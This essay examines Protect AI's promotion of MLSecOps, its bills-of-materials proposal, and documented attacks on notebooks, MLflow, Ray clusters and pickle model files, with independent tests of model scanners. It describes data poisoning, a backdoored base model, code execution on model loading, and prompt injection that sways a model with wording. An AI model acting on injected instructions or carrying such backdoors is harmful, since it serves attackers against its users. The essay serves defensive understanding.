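# Protect AI and MLSecOps: the case for a separate security discipline for machine learning

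## What is MLSecOps, and what part did Protect AI play in it?

MLSecOps, short for machine learning security operations, is the practice of building security into every stage of making and running a machine learning model, starting with the data. Supporters of the term argue that ordinary security work tends to miss the new kinds of things machine learning brings into a company, such as training datasets and files of trained models. Protect AI, a security company in Seattle, took up the term when it launched in December 2022 and spent two and a half years promoting it. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, finished buying Protect AI in July 2025.

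The name comes from DevOps, a way of working in which the people who write software and the people who run it share automated tools and release changes often. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in August 2025, gives the usual account of the drawback: teams shipped faster but still checked security only at the end of each release, and attackers went after misconfigured cloud systems and unvetted open source packages. DevSecOps moves the checks into design, coding and testing, which practitioners call "shifting left" because project diagrams run from left to right.

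MLSecOps adds security to MLOps, just as DevSecOps added it to DevOps. MLOps is roughly DevOps for machine learning, and covers the practices and tools for building, deploying and maintaining models. But a model depends on data as much as on code, and it can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the data it is used on drifts away from the data it was trained on.

### One fraud model, from data to deployment

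Suppose a bank wants a model that flags fraudulent card payments. Its data engineers collect past transactions and label each one honest or fraudulent. A data scientist then tests algorithms in a notebook, an interactive document (usually a Jupyter notebook) that mixes live code, data and results. An attacker can already exploit both steps. Someone who can alter the labels can teach the model that a certain kind of fraud is normal, an attack called data poisoning. The notebook may also hold customer records or a database password, which can leak when people share it.

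The scientist's code uses open source libraries, which depend on other libraries, and the starting point may be a pre-trained model from a public repository such as Hugging Face. All the outside data, code, tools and models that go into the bank's model make up its ML supply chain. In *Secure ML*, a 2022 talk to Python programmers, Alejandro Saucedo warned that an update can add malicious code to a package that the team never chose, many levels down in its dependencies.

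Once the model works, the scientist saves it to a file, a step called serialization. In some formats, loading the file can run code. Saucedo demonstrated this with a toy model that classifies flowers. He inserted an instruction into the saved file. The model still worked, but the server that loaded it also carried out the instruction. The instruction only wrote a text file, but he pointed out that it could just as well have sent the server's secrets to someone else.

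A pipeline, the set of connected tools that moves data and models from training to deployment, then puts the file on a server, where the model takes in a payment and returns a verdict. Anyone who can send it payments can study which ones get through, or query it enough times to build a copy. The bank will also keep retraining the model. CyberDefenders' *What Is MLSecOps?*, a training company's glossary entry, describes a hypothetical fraud model that retrains every night on the transactions it scored that day. An attacker steadily feeds it small numbers of mislabelled payments, and within a few rounds of retraining the model passes the attacker's fraud as normal. Nobody in this example breaks into a server, so a security team that watches for break-ins would find nothing.

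Together, these points make up the system's attack surface. OpenSSF splits the ML lifecycle into nine stages and matches each one to a list of ten machine learning threats from OWASP, a project known for ranking common software flaws. Supply chain attacks appear in eight of the nine stages, more than any other threat.

OpenSSF's working group observes that data scientists and machine learning engineers know much less about security, on average, than ordinary software developers do. Security teams may not know what their colleagues have built. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a Palo Alto Networks podcast episode, Protect AI's co-founder and chief executive, Ian Swanson, said he had asked the security team at a top-ten bank how many models the bank had live. The team guessed hundreds, and the bank's AI team put the number at about 93,000. This is an anecdote from someone who sells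 tools for the problem, and he did not name the bank, but it explains why he tells companies to start by finding out what they have.

### Security of machine learning, not machine learning for security

MLSecOps is about securing machine learning systems, but the name can be mistaken for the use of machine learning in SecOps. In most companies SecOps means watching for intruders and responding to them, and security teams have long used machine learning to catch spam and malware. Early in his talk, Saucedo said there were plenty of resources on machine learning applied to security, but far fewer on his subject, the security of machine learning. The confusion has lasted, and one of the questions for an episode of Google Cloud's security podcast on MLSecOps was "This has nothing to do with SecOps, right?" The two can meet in a single product. A phishing detector uses machine learning for security,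 and keeping scammers from evading it by altering their pages is part of MLSecOps.

### Who coined the term

Several people have a claim, and the paper trail is thin.

The earliest date for the term MLSecOps comes from Eugene Neelou, co-founder of Adversa AI, an Israeli startup that tests AI systems for weaknesses. His conference slides, *Introducing MLSecOps*, list "Coined the term MLSecOps in 2017" among his credentials but cite no document from that year. He gave the talk on 1 December 2022, according to Adversa AI's *MLSecOps* (2022). Protect AI launched two weeks later.

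Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence, a competitor of Protect AI, repeated the 2017 date in his company's *Infusing Security into MLOps* (2023). This is weaker support than it looks, because Anderson cites no source for the date and had organised a hacking competition with Neelou in 2022, so he may simply have been passing on what Neelou told him. As a competitor, he also had some reason to credit someone other than Protect AI.

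Saucedo's use is easier to date. EuroPython's *Secure Python ML* (2022), the programme entry for another of his talks, advertises an introduction to "the conceptual and practical topics around MLSecOps" on 15 July 2022, five months before Protect AI went public. In *Secure ML*, Saucedo treated the word as an umbrella term and noted that SecOps and DevSecOps already existed. He did not present it as his invention.

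Others credit Protect AI. The analyst firm Intellyx calls MLSecOps "Protect AI's term" in *Protect AI*. Swanson made a weaker claim in January 2026, when he told Palo Alto Networks that Protect AI "helped coin" the term three and a half to four years earlier, as a play on DevSecOps. That would be around the first half of 2022, close to the time of Saucedo's talks. Anyone who knew the words MLOps and DevSecOps could have combined them, so several people probably did so independently. However, Protect AI was not the first to use the term in public, and Neelou's 2017 date is possible but undocumented.

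The ideas behind MLSecOps were in circulation as well as the term. Neelou's slides list typical problems and remedies for planning, data collection, building, validation, deployment and monitoring. Neelou concludes that traditional cybersecurity does not help and that companies must secure the whole AI system as well as the model. Saucedo adapted OWASP's list of ten software flaws. *The MLSecOps Top 10*, from the Institute for Ethical AI, the research centre where he is chief scientist, gives each flaw a machine learning equivalent, such as a model that anyone can query for "broken access control" and an exploit planted in a model file for "injection".

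### How Protect AI spread it

Protect AI brought money and a plan to turn the term MLSecOps into the name of a market. Swanson had been a vice president of machine learning at Oracle before leading the AI business at Amazon Web Services (AWS), where, he says, he saw risks specific to AI and no security companies working on them. In its launch release of 15 December 2022, Protect AI announced $13.5 million in seed funding and said it was ready to "define and lead a new market segment" called MLSecOps. It described the practice as introducing security earlier in model development, and it released its first product, a notebook scanner called NB Defense, for free.

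In the same release, Mark Kraynak of Acrew Capital, one of the investors, argued that security for each new kind of application develops in the same order: people learn that vulnerabilities exist, then get tools to find them, then learn which ones matter, and finally automate the repairs. If that is right, a company that wants to sell the later steps has to begin with education. The word "MLSecOps" needed explaining in 2022. In the launch coverage listed by Protect AI (2022), outlets that reprinted the release's headline used the word, while TechCrunch, GeekWire and SiliconANGLE wrote headlines without it. An interviewer still called it "a new term" in Snyk's *The Five Pillars of MLSecOps with Ian Swanson*. Swanson said there that the company chose "machine learning" over "AI" out of respect for the people who build models, and because it wanted to focus on how they develop them.

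On 30 March 2023 Protect AI (2023) opened an MLSecOps community, with a website of learning resources, a weekly podcast, events and a Slack group. Protect AI sorted the subject under five headings, which became the "pillars" of its argument. In September 2024 it added a free online course, MLSecOps Foundations, led by Diana Kelley, its chief information security officer. The course had 20 modules of about three minutes each.

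Protect AI's *The MLSecOps Podcast* ran for 58 episodes over three seasons and covered much more than hacking. In one episode, the Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal discussed risk assessment and regulation for generative AI. Another covered how purchasing departments should handle AI risk. Martin Stanley of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was a guest host, and Nicole Nichols of Palo Alto Networks was a guest before her company bought Protect AI. The bug hunter Robbe Van Roey described how he had found flaws that let an attacker run code remotely in BentoML and LangChain, two tools for building AI applications.

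The show also marketed Protect AI's products. The notes to the last episodes all end with links to them, including the company's model scanner and testing service. The third season ended on 21 July 2025 with highlights from more than 20 guests, one day before Protect AI's sale to Palo Alto Networks reportedly closed.

No new episode had followed by April 2026. According to Swanson, Palo Alto Networks took two and a half months to integrate Protect AI's products into its own platform, Prisma AIRS. The community seems to have faded more slowly. The course page was still up in September 2025, and in February 2026 a Palo Alto Networks page on AI security still linked to the MLSecOps community site for events. The only event it advertised was a livestream on 12 March. The listing gave no year and had the same title as a July 2025 podcast episode, so it may have been a leftover. By May the company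 had an AI page under another name, "AI Nexus Galaxy". It is unclear whether the course still takes students or anyone still uses the Slack group.

### Who else took it up

Other organisations now use the term MLSecOps, mostly without tracing it to Protect AI. Evans and Shorov (2025), in *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, the blog post that introduced the OpenSSF guide, describe the guide as a joint effort by Dell and Ericsson that grew out of an earlier Ericsson paper on MLSecOps in telecoms. The guide's references list Protect AI only as the maker of three free tools: NB Defense, the model file scanner ModelScan, and LLM Guard, which checks the inputs and outputs of language models.

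OpenSSF makes a more modest claim for MLSecOps than a phrase like "new market segment" suggests. It describes the practice as "an additional layer on top of existing cybersecurity mechanisms" and advises organisations to have those mechanisms in good order first.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that writes security guidance for industry, published *MLOps Overview* (2025) in the same month. It defines MLSecOps as MLOps with security principles embedded throughout, which means protecting the confidentiality, integrity, availability and traceability of the data, the software and the model. Its footnotes cite Google, OWASP and academic work, but not Protect AI. Protect AI could still have influenced the paper, since contributors to a different Alliance project had been on the company's podcast a few months before. The paper leaves recommendations to later papers in a planned series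 of four. It closes by inviting contributors to help reach "MLSecOps consensus", so the Alliance evidently did not think one existed yet.

The two bodies differ on what the term covers. OpenSSF wrote mainly about classic machine learning, such as the bank's fraud model, because it thought the rush to generative AI had left classic machine learning short of guidance. The Alliance wants the single term MLOps to cover large language models and AI agents as well.

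Academics have their own variant, SecMLOps. Carleton University's *New Publication* (2026) announced an article in *Empirical Software Engineering* that sets out a SecMLOps framework for the whole lifecycle and quantifies how much security measures reduce system performance. The different name suggests, but does not prove, a separate origin. *Understanding machine learning security operations (MLSecOps)*, from the security vendor CrowdStrike, calls the field "an emerging discipline" and explains it to customers much as Protect AI did.

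Saucedo's version has outlasted Protect AI's podcast. He became founding chair of a machine learning security committee at the LF AI & Data Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which has promoted his Top 10. In August 2026, the Institute for Ethical AI's *Agentic & ML Security* still presented that list as part of a current programme, which now also includes a review of OWASP's guidance on AI agents.

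## Why did Protect AI say machine learning needs its own security discipline?

Ian Swanson made Protect AI's case most fully in two places in 2023. One was his interview with Snyk, a company that sells security tools to software developers. The other was his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, *Considering DHS' and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2023). (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, and CISA is its cybersecurity agency.) He never set it out as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

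1. Companies and governments already depend on machine learning. Swanson's usual example is a bank that uses a model every time it moves money.
2. People build models differently from ordinary software, out of data as well as code, and the result keeps changing.
3. Security teams usually see only the finished model, so they miss most of the places where someone could tamper with it.
4. Nobody can check or protect a step they cannot see.
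5. So machine learning needs security practices of its own, starting with a record of what went into each model.

Few people would dispute that companies rely on machine learning, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that models differ from ordinary software. Swanson supported that claim with four contrasts.

### Four contrasts with ordinary software

He called the first contrast "management." A software team mainly has to track changes to its code, but a machine learning team also has to watch the conditions around the model, because a change in the data can create a new threat even if nobody has edited anything.

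Swanson said that governance of software is about "rules and terms", while governance of machine learning is about "use and impact". A code library comes with the same licence whether a bank uses it to sort email or to refuse loans, but a regulator will treat a model very differently in those two cases.

Programmers often develop software in a stand-in environment, but data scientists often work on the live system. They connect a notebook to sensitive data, install open source packages and run experiments before they submit any code, so a security check that runs at submission comes too late to cover this work.

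The last difference is in auditing. A software auditor can look at the version history, but someone auditing a model also needs to know how the training data changed, and often only the person who built the model knows that.

Snyk's host, Guy Podjarny, pointed out that poor audit practices are typical of any new technology. He also joked that everybody in software has "battle scars" from changing live systems directly. Both remarks weaken the case for a separate discipline, since teaching data scientists what programmers already know could fix bad habits in development and record-keeping. The differences in management and governance are harder to dismiss, because they come from what models are made of and what people use them for.

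### From visibility to audit to policy

Swanson divided the work into five "pillars": supply chain vulnerability, model provenance, governance and compliance, trusted AI, and adversarial machine learning.

Swanson put the supply chain first because data scientists build mostly on other people's work. His example was a severe flaw in MLflow, a popular tool for managing models. Podjarny asked whether existing supply chain tools, such as Snyk's own, would be enough. Swanson answered that the main gap was visibility. When a company sends a model for security testing, the testers usually see only the finished file and none of the steps that produced it. He said that once they can see those steps, they might well use Snyk's tests.

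Model provenance is the record of who built a model, what they built it from, and how it changed. Swanson had seen large companies write a long document for each model and approve it when the model went live, but such a document describes only a single moment. He wanted a record of every step, with snapshots that an auditor could replay.

His example was an unnamed healthcare organisation where an insider with access to patient data copied it out while building models. The organisation looked only at the finished models, so it was slow to notice and could not reconstruct what the insider had done. This is a good argument for keeping records but a weaker one for a new discipline, because ordinary access logs on the patient database might also have caught the copying.

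Governance and compliance depend on both visibility and auditability. Suppose the bank from the earlier example wants a rule that no model trained on European customers' data goes live without a privacy review. To enforce it, the bank must first know which datasets went into each model (visibility), and then be able to show who added the European records, when, and to which version (auditability). Swanson expected catching up to be a "massive effort", since companies would also have to trace how they had built models that went live a decade ago.

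Trusted AI, which covers fairness, bias and whether anyone can explain a model's decisions, fits the sequence less well. Swanson said that machine learning teams usually own this work and that legal departments were increasingly involved, which leaves open whether it belongs under security at all. In a later article for Forbes, he tied it back to the others by arguing that a full list of a model's ingredients makes it possible to explain the model. This is overstated, because such a list might help the bank trace a bias to a particular dataset but would not explain why the model blocked one customer's payment.

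### Why adversarial attacks came last

Adversarial machine learning covers attacks that fool a model, copy it, extract data from it or poison it, and the defences against those attacks. It was by far the most studied of the five subjects, with thousands of research papers, yet Swanson ranked it last and called it "a little bit more future state".

His reason was practical. He said most of the papers assumed that the attacker had complete access to the model, which real attackers seldom have. Simple precautions also stop many of the attacks. For instance, copying a model from outside may take hundreds of thousands of queries, and the owner can prevent this by limiting how many each user may send.

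Prompt injection undercut this reasoning. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts hostile instructions into the text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and no special mathematics. Podjarny explained that the defences are often written instructions too, so an attacker can use wording alone to get the model to ignore them. Swanson agreed that prompt injection had advanced the practicality of adversarial machine learning "by almost a decade", but he kept the subject fifth on his list in the Forbes article.

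The low ranking was doubtful even before prompt injection. Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence gave two cases of criminals fooling face recognition for money, neither of which required a flaw in the supply chain. In 2018, two people in China got past a tax system's face check and issued $77 million in fraudulent invoices. A man in New Jersey fooled the identity service ID.me and filed $900,000 in false unemployment claims.

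### The bill of materials, worked through

Swanson wanted a record called a machine learning bill of materials, or MLBOM. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. When someone finds a flaw in a code library, a company with SBOMs can look up which of its products contain that library.

Here is a short, made-up MLBOM for the bank's fraud model, a public model that the bank fine-tuned (trained further on its own data). It uses the kinds of fields recommended by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a group of national cybersecurity agencies.

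| Entry | What the bank records | In an ordinary SBOM? |
|---|---|---|
| Code libraries | Names and versions | Yes |
| Server software | Name and version of the program that loads the model | Yes |
| Base model | PayBase 2.1, its publisher, download date and hash | No |
| Training data | 14 months of card payments; contains personal data; hash | No |
| Labels | Outside contractor, and the labelling tool it used | No |
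| Training | Fine-tuned on 3 May, with the settings used | No |
| Finished model | Fraud model 7, derived from PayBase 2.1; hash | No |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

Now suppose the publisher of PayBase announces in June that an intruder had replaced version 2.1 with a backdoored copy, so that any payment with a certain reference code passes as legitimate. The bank finds nothing in its ordinary SBOMs, but a search of its MLBOMs finds fraud model 7 and every other model built on the same base. The hash shows whether the bank downloaded the tampered copy.

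If the bank built its model on the tampered copy, it cannot fix the model with a patch. Anderson noted that engineers could correct a few lines of code but had no way to make a model unlearn a backdoor. The bank has to withdraw the model and retrain it from a clean base, using the data and settings recorded in the MLBOM. If the labelling contractor had been compromised instead, the MLBOM would show which models used the contractor's labels.

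The list would not have alerted the bank to any danger before the publisher's announcement, because it records what the bank used, not whether it was safe. It is also less useful for a model that a vendor runs on its own servers. The G7 group says that whoever writes the list should enter the hash as unknown if they cannot access the file. The group also warns that a list is not enough on its own and that companies need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

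### What Swanson asked Congress for

Swanson presented the idea to Congress on 12 December 2023. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he asked members whether they would eat a slice of cake without knowing who baked it or what was in it. He then asked whether any company or agency could produce a complete inventory of its models, and said it was unlikely.

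He wanted the government to require both makers and users of AI to "see, know, and manage" their risk. "See" meant having systems that show threats inside machine learning systems. "Know" meant finding weaknesses by creating MLBOMs and scanning models and tools. "Manage" meant having written policies, incident response plans, and human checks. These steps roughly repeat the sequence from visibility to policy in terms a legislator could use.

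Swanson made three recommendations:

- The government should create an MLBOM standard with NIST, the US standards agency, because ordinary SBOMs do not adequately cover data, algorithms and training.
- It should invest in protecting open source AI software, partly through bug bounties, which pay researchers for finding flaws.
- It should keep consulting startups as well as large companies when it makes AI policy.

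The written testimony cites a study finding that nearly 80% of AI, analytics and big data systems use open source software. At the hearing, Swanson said that 80% of the components in AI are open source, which is a different and much stronger claim. The written version is the one to quote, though the case for protecting open source software does not depend on the stronger claim.

### What became of the MLBOM

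The idea was already circulating when Swanson testified. Months earlier, he had told Snyk that the groups behind CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main SBOM formats, were calling for an AI version. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes an August 2023 CISA post arguing that since AI is software, SBOMs should cover models and their data. Swanson and CISA agreed on what to record but differed on whether it needed its own standard.

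Friedman and Leiserson report that by June 2026 the CycloneDX and SPDX formats both had ways to record models, datasets, provenance and licences, though practical use was still at an early stage.

The G7 group followed with a general vision in June 2025 and a detailed list in May 2026, with about fifty fields in seven categories. The list covers nearly everything Swanson had asked for, including where training data came from and which earlier model a new one derives from. But the group calls it an "SBOM for AI", which keeps it within the framework Swanson had called inadequate, and says it adds to the ordinary SBOM because AI systems "are also software systems". In July 2026 CISA and its partners updated their general SBOM guidance. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian partner, says that AI may need extra entries but that every effort should begin with the general list.

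He did not get a binding standard. The G7 list is voluntary, although the law firm Morgan Lewis thinks it could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). Friedman and Leiserson doubt that a list of "minimum elements" can work as a minimum if none of them is mandatory. They also find some fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. In their view, there was still no broad agreement on what an AI bill of materials must contain, and without that agreement companies might spend money collecting data that does little to reduce risk.

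The testimony probably contributed little to this. The idea predates it, and the G7 group's short reference list does not include Protect AI.

### Do models really keep changing?

Swanson told Snyk that a machine learning system is "constantly learning". His colleague Diana Kelley wrote in a column for SC Media that models are "constantly retrained" as they take in new data. OpenSSF's guide similarly contrasts traditional software with models that "continuously evolve".

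This is wrong for many models, or at least badly put. A typical model stops learning when training ends. The team saves it to a file, which stays the same until someone trains and releases a new version, though the data drifts in the meantime. The MLBOM itself relies on the file staying the same, since a hash is only useful for identifying a model that doesn't change.

Swanson also overstated how stable ordinary software is. He said deployed software probably won't fail as long as its requirements stay the same. But software that nobody has touched can become dangerous when someone discovers a flaw in it. One example is Log4j, a logging library with a notorious flaw, which Swanson himself cited when he predicted a similar disaster for AI.

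A narrower version of the claim holds. Some models retrain on a schedule, like the hypothetical fraud model that retrains every night. Each retraining is in effect a new release, which a company can number, test and roll back like any other software. But the new behaviour comes from thousands of data records that no one has reviewed the way a programmer reviews code. That is a good reason to control training data, even if models don't change constantly.

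### "At its core, AI is software"

Garbarino opened the hearing with this objection. He said AI is software, so CISA should build it into existing efforts and not create "entirely new ones unique to AI". Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed that many existing security principles apply, and praised CISA for including AI in its SBOM programme. Two witnesses made similar arguments. Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM urged the government not to duplicate existing work. Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara, a data and technology company, said CISA didn't need to write its own AI risk framework when NIST already had one, and warned that overlapping requirements would hurt smaller manufacturers.

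None of them was answering Swanson directly. They were mostly talking about what one government agency should do, and a company could accept everything they said and still decide that its data scientists need different security practices. Moore's position was also more mixed than her slogan. She said in her written statement that traditional controls alone may not be enough for AI, and she told the members that teams testing AI systems need data scientists as well as security specialists.

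Swanson's own position was mixed too. He told the subcommittee that AI is different from typical software because "it's not just code. It's data." But he had told Snyk that he was not insisting on new tools, and that companies mainly needed to connect machine learning to the security practices they already had. That makes MLSecOps look more like an extension of DevSecOps than a separate discipline.

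In February 2023, Anderson accepted that machine learning systems are software and said that existing tools could already scan a model's code libraries for known flaws. Those tools did not check whether the model file itself was safe to load. This gap is real but fairly ordinary, since security companies have often added scanners for new kinds of file. The trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are a harder problem. Flaws are hard to find by reading the weights, so someone has to test the model's behaviour, and even then they may not be able to remove a flaw they find.

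If Anderson is right, the best argument for a separate discipline is that existing security methods fail against backdoors and adversarial inputs, the subject Swanson ranked last. Those methods carry over most easily to supply chain and provenance, which he ranked first. His order makes sense as advice on what a company should do first, but it is a poor guide to what is new about machine learning.

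### What Protect AI stood to gain

Protect AI had an obvious commercial interest in these arguments. A company that treats AI security as ordinary software security will probably ask its existing suppliers to add a feature, while one that sees a new discipline may set aside a new budget. Swanson, who headed the startup, asked Congress to listen to startups. He told Snyk that Protect AI focused on bills of materials, and at the hearing he asked the government to make companies produce them. When a member asked whether that was feasible, he replied that "software from my company and others" could do it.

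His commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, especially those that rest on his word alone, such as the "millions" of models in use across the country, but it doesn't show that they are false. His critics had interests as well. IBM sells advice on securing AI, and a manufacturer like Hitachi would have to comply with any new rules. CISA had called for recording models and data before he testified, and the G7 agencies later did the same. These agencies had no product to sell, so their support for an inventory is more independent than the support for a separate discipline, which, at least in 2023, came much more from companies that hoped to supply one.

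## How can notebooks, pipelines and model files be attacked, and how strong is the evidence?

The evidence is strongest for pipelines, where criminals have taken over hundreds of real systems. There is much less evidence for notebooks. The published numbers for model files are large, but they mostly count files that can run code, and many harmless files can do that too.

### Notebooks

Shared notebooks can leak customer records because a notebook saves results next to the code that produced them. If a data scientist at the bank prints ten rows of the payments table to check a query, those customers' details stay in the file, as does any password typed into the code. NB Defense, Protect AI's notebook scanner, looked for passwords and access keys, personal data, and libraries with known flaws or restrictive licences.

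Protect AI said at its launch that it had examined more than 1,000 public notebooks and found exposed secrets and personal data. It gave no rates, so this shows only that such leaks happen. Attackers can also use notebooks to target the people who open them. *Towards Secure MLOps*, a survey of attacks by Patel, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), cites a case in which someone hid a malicious script in a notebook shared through Google Colab, an online notebook service.

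### The MLflow flaw

The flaw that Swanson cited in MLflow, the model management tool, was probably CVE-2023-1177, made public in March 2023. (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws.) An MLflow server should serve files only from certain folders. In versions before 2.2.1, a request could use a file path that led outside those folders to other files on the machine, which is called path traversal. *CVE-2023-1177*, a copy of the advisory from the security company Averlon, describes the result as remote file access. On a bank's server, those files might include training data or the keys to its cloud account.

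OSV's *CVE-2023-1177* (2023), a record imported from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker who can reach the server over a network needs no password and no mistake by a user. A later copy of the US record, *CVE-2023-1177* (2023), gives a score of 9.3, which is still "critical". According to GCVE, a public catalogue of flaws, decoy servers were still recording attempts to exploit the flaw in September 2026.

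Path traversal is one of the oldest flaws in web servers, and an ordinary software update fixed it here. But a security team can install the update only if it knows the data scientists are running MLflow. This example therefore supports Swanson's point about visibility much better than it supports the need for a separate discipline.

### ShadowRay

Ray is an open source tool that spreads AI work over many machines. In late 2023, researchers from Protect AI and elsewhere reported five flaws in it to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, which was that Ray runs any job sent to its control panel without checking who sent it. Anyscale answered that Ray is meant to run code, and that users are responsible for keeping it on a protected network.

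In March 2024 Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters (groups of connected machines). The earliest traces dated from September 2023, before the flaws in Ray became public. The attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners or a way to control the machines remotely on most of these clusters. Oligo also found database passwords and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe.

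Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that attackers might have taken over were worth "almost a billion USD". It put the yearly rent of the most expensive machines on Amazon's cloud at $858,480 each, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,200 of them for a year. Patel and colleagues mistakenly write that the attackers took more than $1 billion worth of data, but Oligo gave no figure for the value of stolen data.

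*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), Oligo's follow-up report, describes a larger wave of attacks by a new group, which used Ray's own scheduling feature to spread malware to every machine in a cluster. The group kept its processor use to about 60% to avoid notice, shut down rival criminals' miners, and had infected machines check for new versions of the malware every 15 minutes. Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. They confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or already compromised, and some were decoys.

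ShadowRay is the best evidence that criminals attack machine learning pipelines. The attackers found control panels that anyone on the internet could use. This method had nothing to do with machine learning, and a firewall would have kept the attackers out.

Two details do fit Protect AI's argument. Oligo says the AI specialists who set up Ray often didn't know about the danger. Also, because Anyscale disputed the flaw, Google's database of open source vulnerabilities at first left it out, and many scanning tools didn't flag it. A company that routinely scanned for known flaws could therefore still have missed this one.

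### What a stolen login can reach

Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, tested three commercial platforms for IBM's X-Force Red, a team that plays the attacker to find weaknesses. They worked through one scenario for each:

- On Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login and then downloads the company's models.
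- On BigML, the attacker finds an access key that someone left in a public code repository and uses it to download private datasets.
- On Google's Vertex AI, the attacker takes over an engineer's computer, copies the Google Cloud login stored there, and exports every model the engineer can open.

All three scenarios give the attacker a valid login, so they are evidence of how much one data scientist's account can access, not of flaws in the platforms. The usual precautions against stolen logins would help. The finding most specific to machine learning is that few public rules existed for detecting misuse of these platforms. For example, a bank might get an alert when someone copies its customer database but not when someone exports its fraud model.

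### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, one of the main tools for building models, uses it by default. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and the loading program follows them:

1. The loader finds the list of instructions inside the model file.
2. It carries them out in order. Most of them create simple things such as numbers, text and lists.
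3. Some instructions give the name of a function, and the loader fetches it from the software installed on the machine.
4. Others tell the loader to run that function on inputs that also come from the file. A normal model uses this to rebuild its layers.
5. At the end, the loader returns the finished model.

An attacker can make step 3 fetch a function that runs operating system commands. Step 4 then runs the attacker's command during loading, before the model makes any predictions, with all the access of the person who loaded it.

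A weights-only format such as safetensors has no instructions for fetching or running functions. The file holds the model's numbers and a header that describes how they are arranged, and the loader only has to copy the numbers into memory. But the user also needs code that defines how the layers fit together, and that code can be malicious if it comes from a stranger. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about weights-only files in general.

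A format that replaces pickle can still be attacked if it describes a whole model. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and Skops, two tools that store a model's structure as structured text. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code, and the maintainers have since fixed them. Some got around a Keras setting called "safe mode". The name seems to reassure people more than it should. In a small survey of 53 practitioners, 83% worried about malicious code when safe mode was off, compared with 15% when it was on.

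Pickle is still widely used. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM were among the publishers.

### What Protect AI's scans counted

A scanner reads a model file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. ModelScan, the free scanner Protect AI released in August 2023, mostly compares that list with a list of dangerous functions, while other scanners compare it with a list of permitted ones. These checks look for code, so they do not detect a backdoor in the weights.

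The weakness of this method is that the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. For example, `getattr` looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to retrieve a dangerous command, but YOLO, a popular family of image recognition models, uses it to rebuild a normal layer.

Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reports a scan of more than 400,000 models on Hugging Face. The scan found 3,354 models, less than 1%, that could run code when loaded or used. Hugging Face's own checks had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe, mostly because they covered only pickle files, while Protect AI's scanner, ModelScan, also covered other formats. This shows a gap in Hugging Face's checks, but not that all 1,347 models were attacks. At least one model that Protect AI examined did contain code to download and run a program.

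Hugging Face later let Protect AI scan all its public models with Guardian, the company's commercial scanner. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It had reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about seven per flagged model. The flagged models are not necessarily malicious, because Guardian treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent".

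The competing company JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning, and judged more than 96% of them to be false alarms. It also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", and argued that users would learn to ignore the label. JFrog was launching its own scanner on the site at the time, so it had a reason to make the existing ones look bad. But Qin and colleagues also found false alarms in their sample of popular repositories. They manually inspected the 21 files that Hugging Face had marked unsafe, and all were harmless.

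### Two independent tests

Digregorio and colleagues uploaded 11 test files to Hugging Face, with the site's permission. Seven contained an attack. Protect AI's scanner marked two of the seven as unsafe and one as suspicious, gave no result for another, and reported "No issue" for the remaining three. It also marked two of the four harmless files as suspicious, because they contained Lambda layers, a Keras feature for adding custom code to a model.

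Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers chose them to test particular weaknesses. Protect AI's scanner was also the only one on the site to catch the first of the new Keras flaws. More worryingly, Hugging Face labelled two of the three "No issue" files "Safe", although both were attacks. This happened because they were in the Skops format, which neither Protect AI's scanner nor any of the others supported.

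Qin and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They compared ModelScan with PickleScan (used by Hugging Face), Fickling (from the security company Trail of Bits) and their own scanner, DITTO. Each scanner's error rates cover only the files it could read.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
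| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

ModelScan raised far fewer false alarms than the other two existing scanners, but it could not read a fifth of the files. According to the paper's figures, it caught 76 of the 92 malicious files, passed 7 as safe and failed to read the other 9. Fickling flagged nearly everything because its default list permits very few functions.

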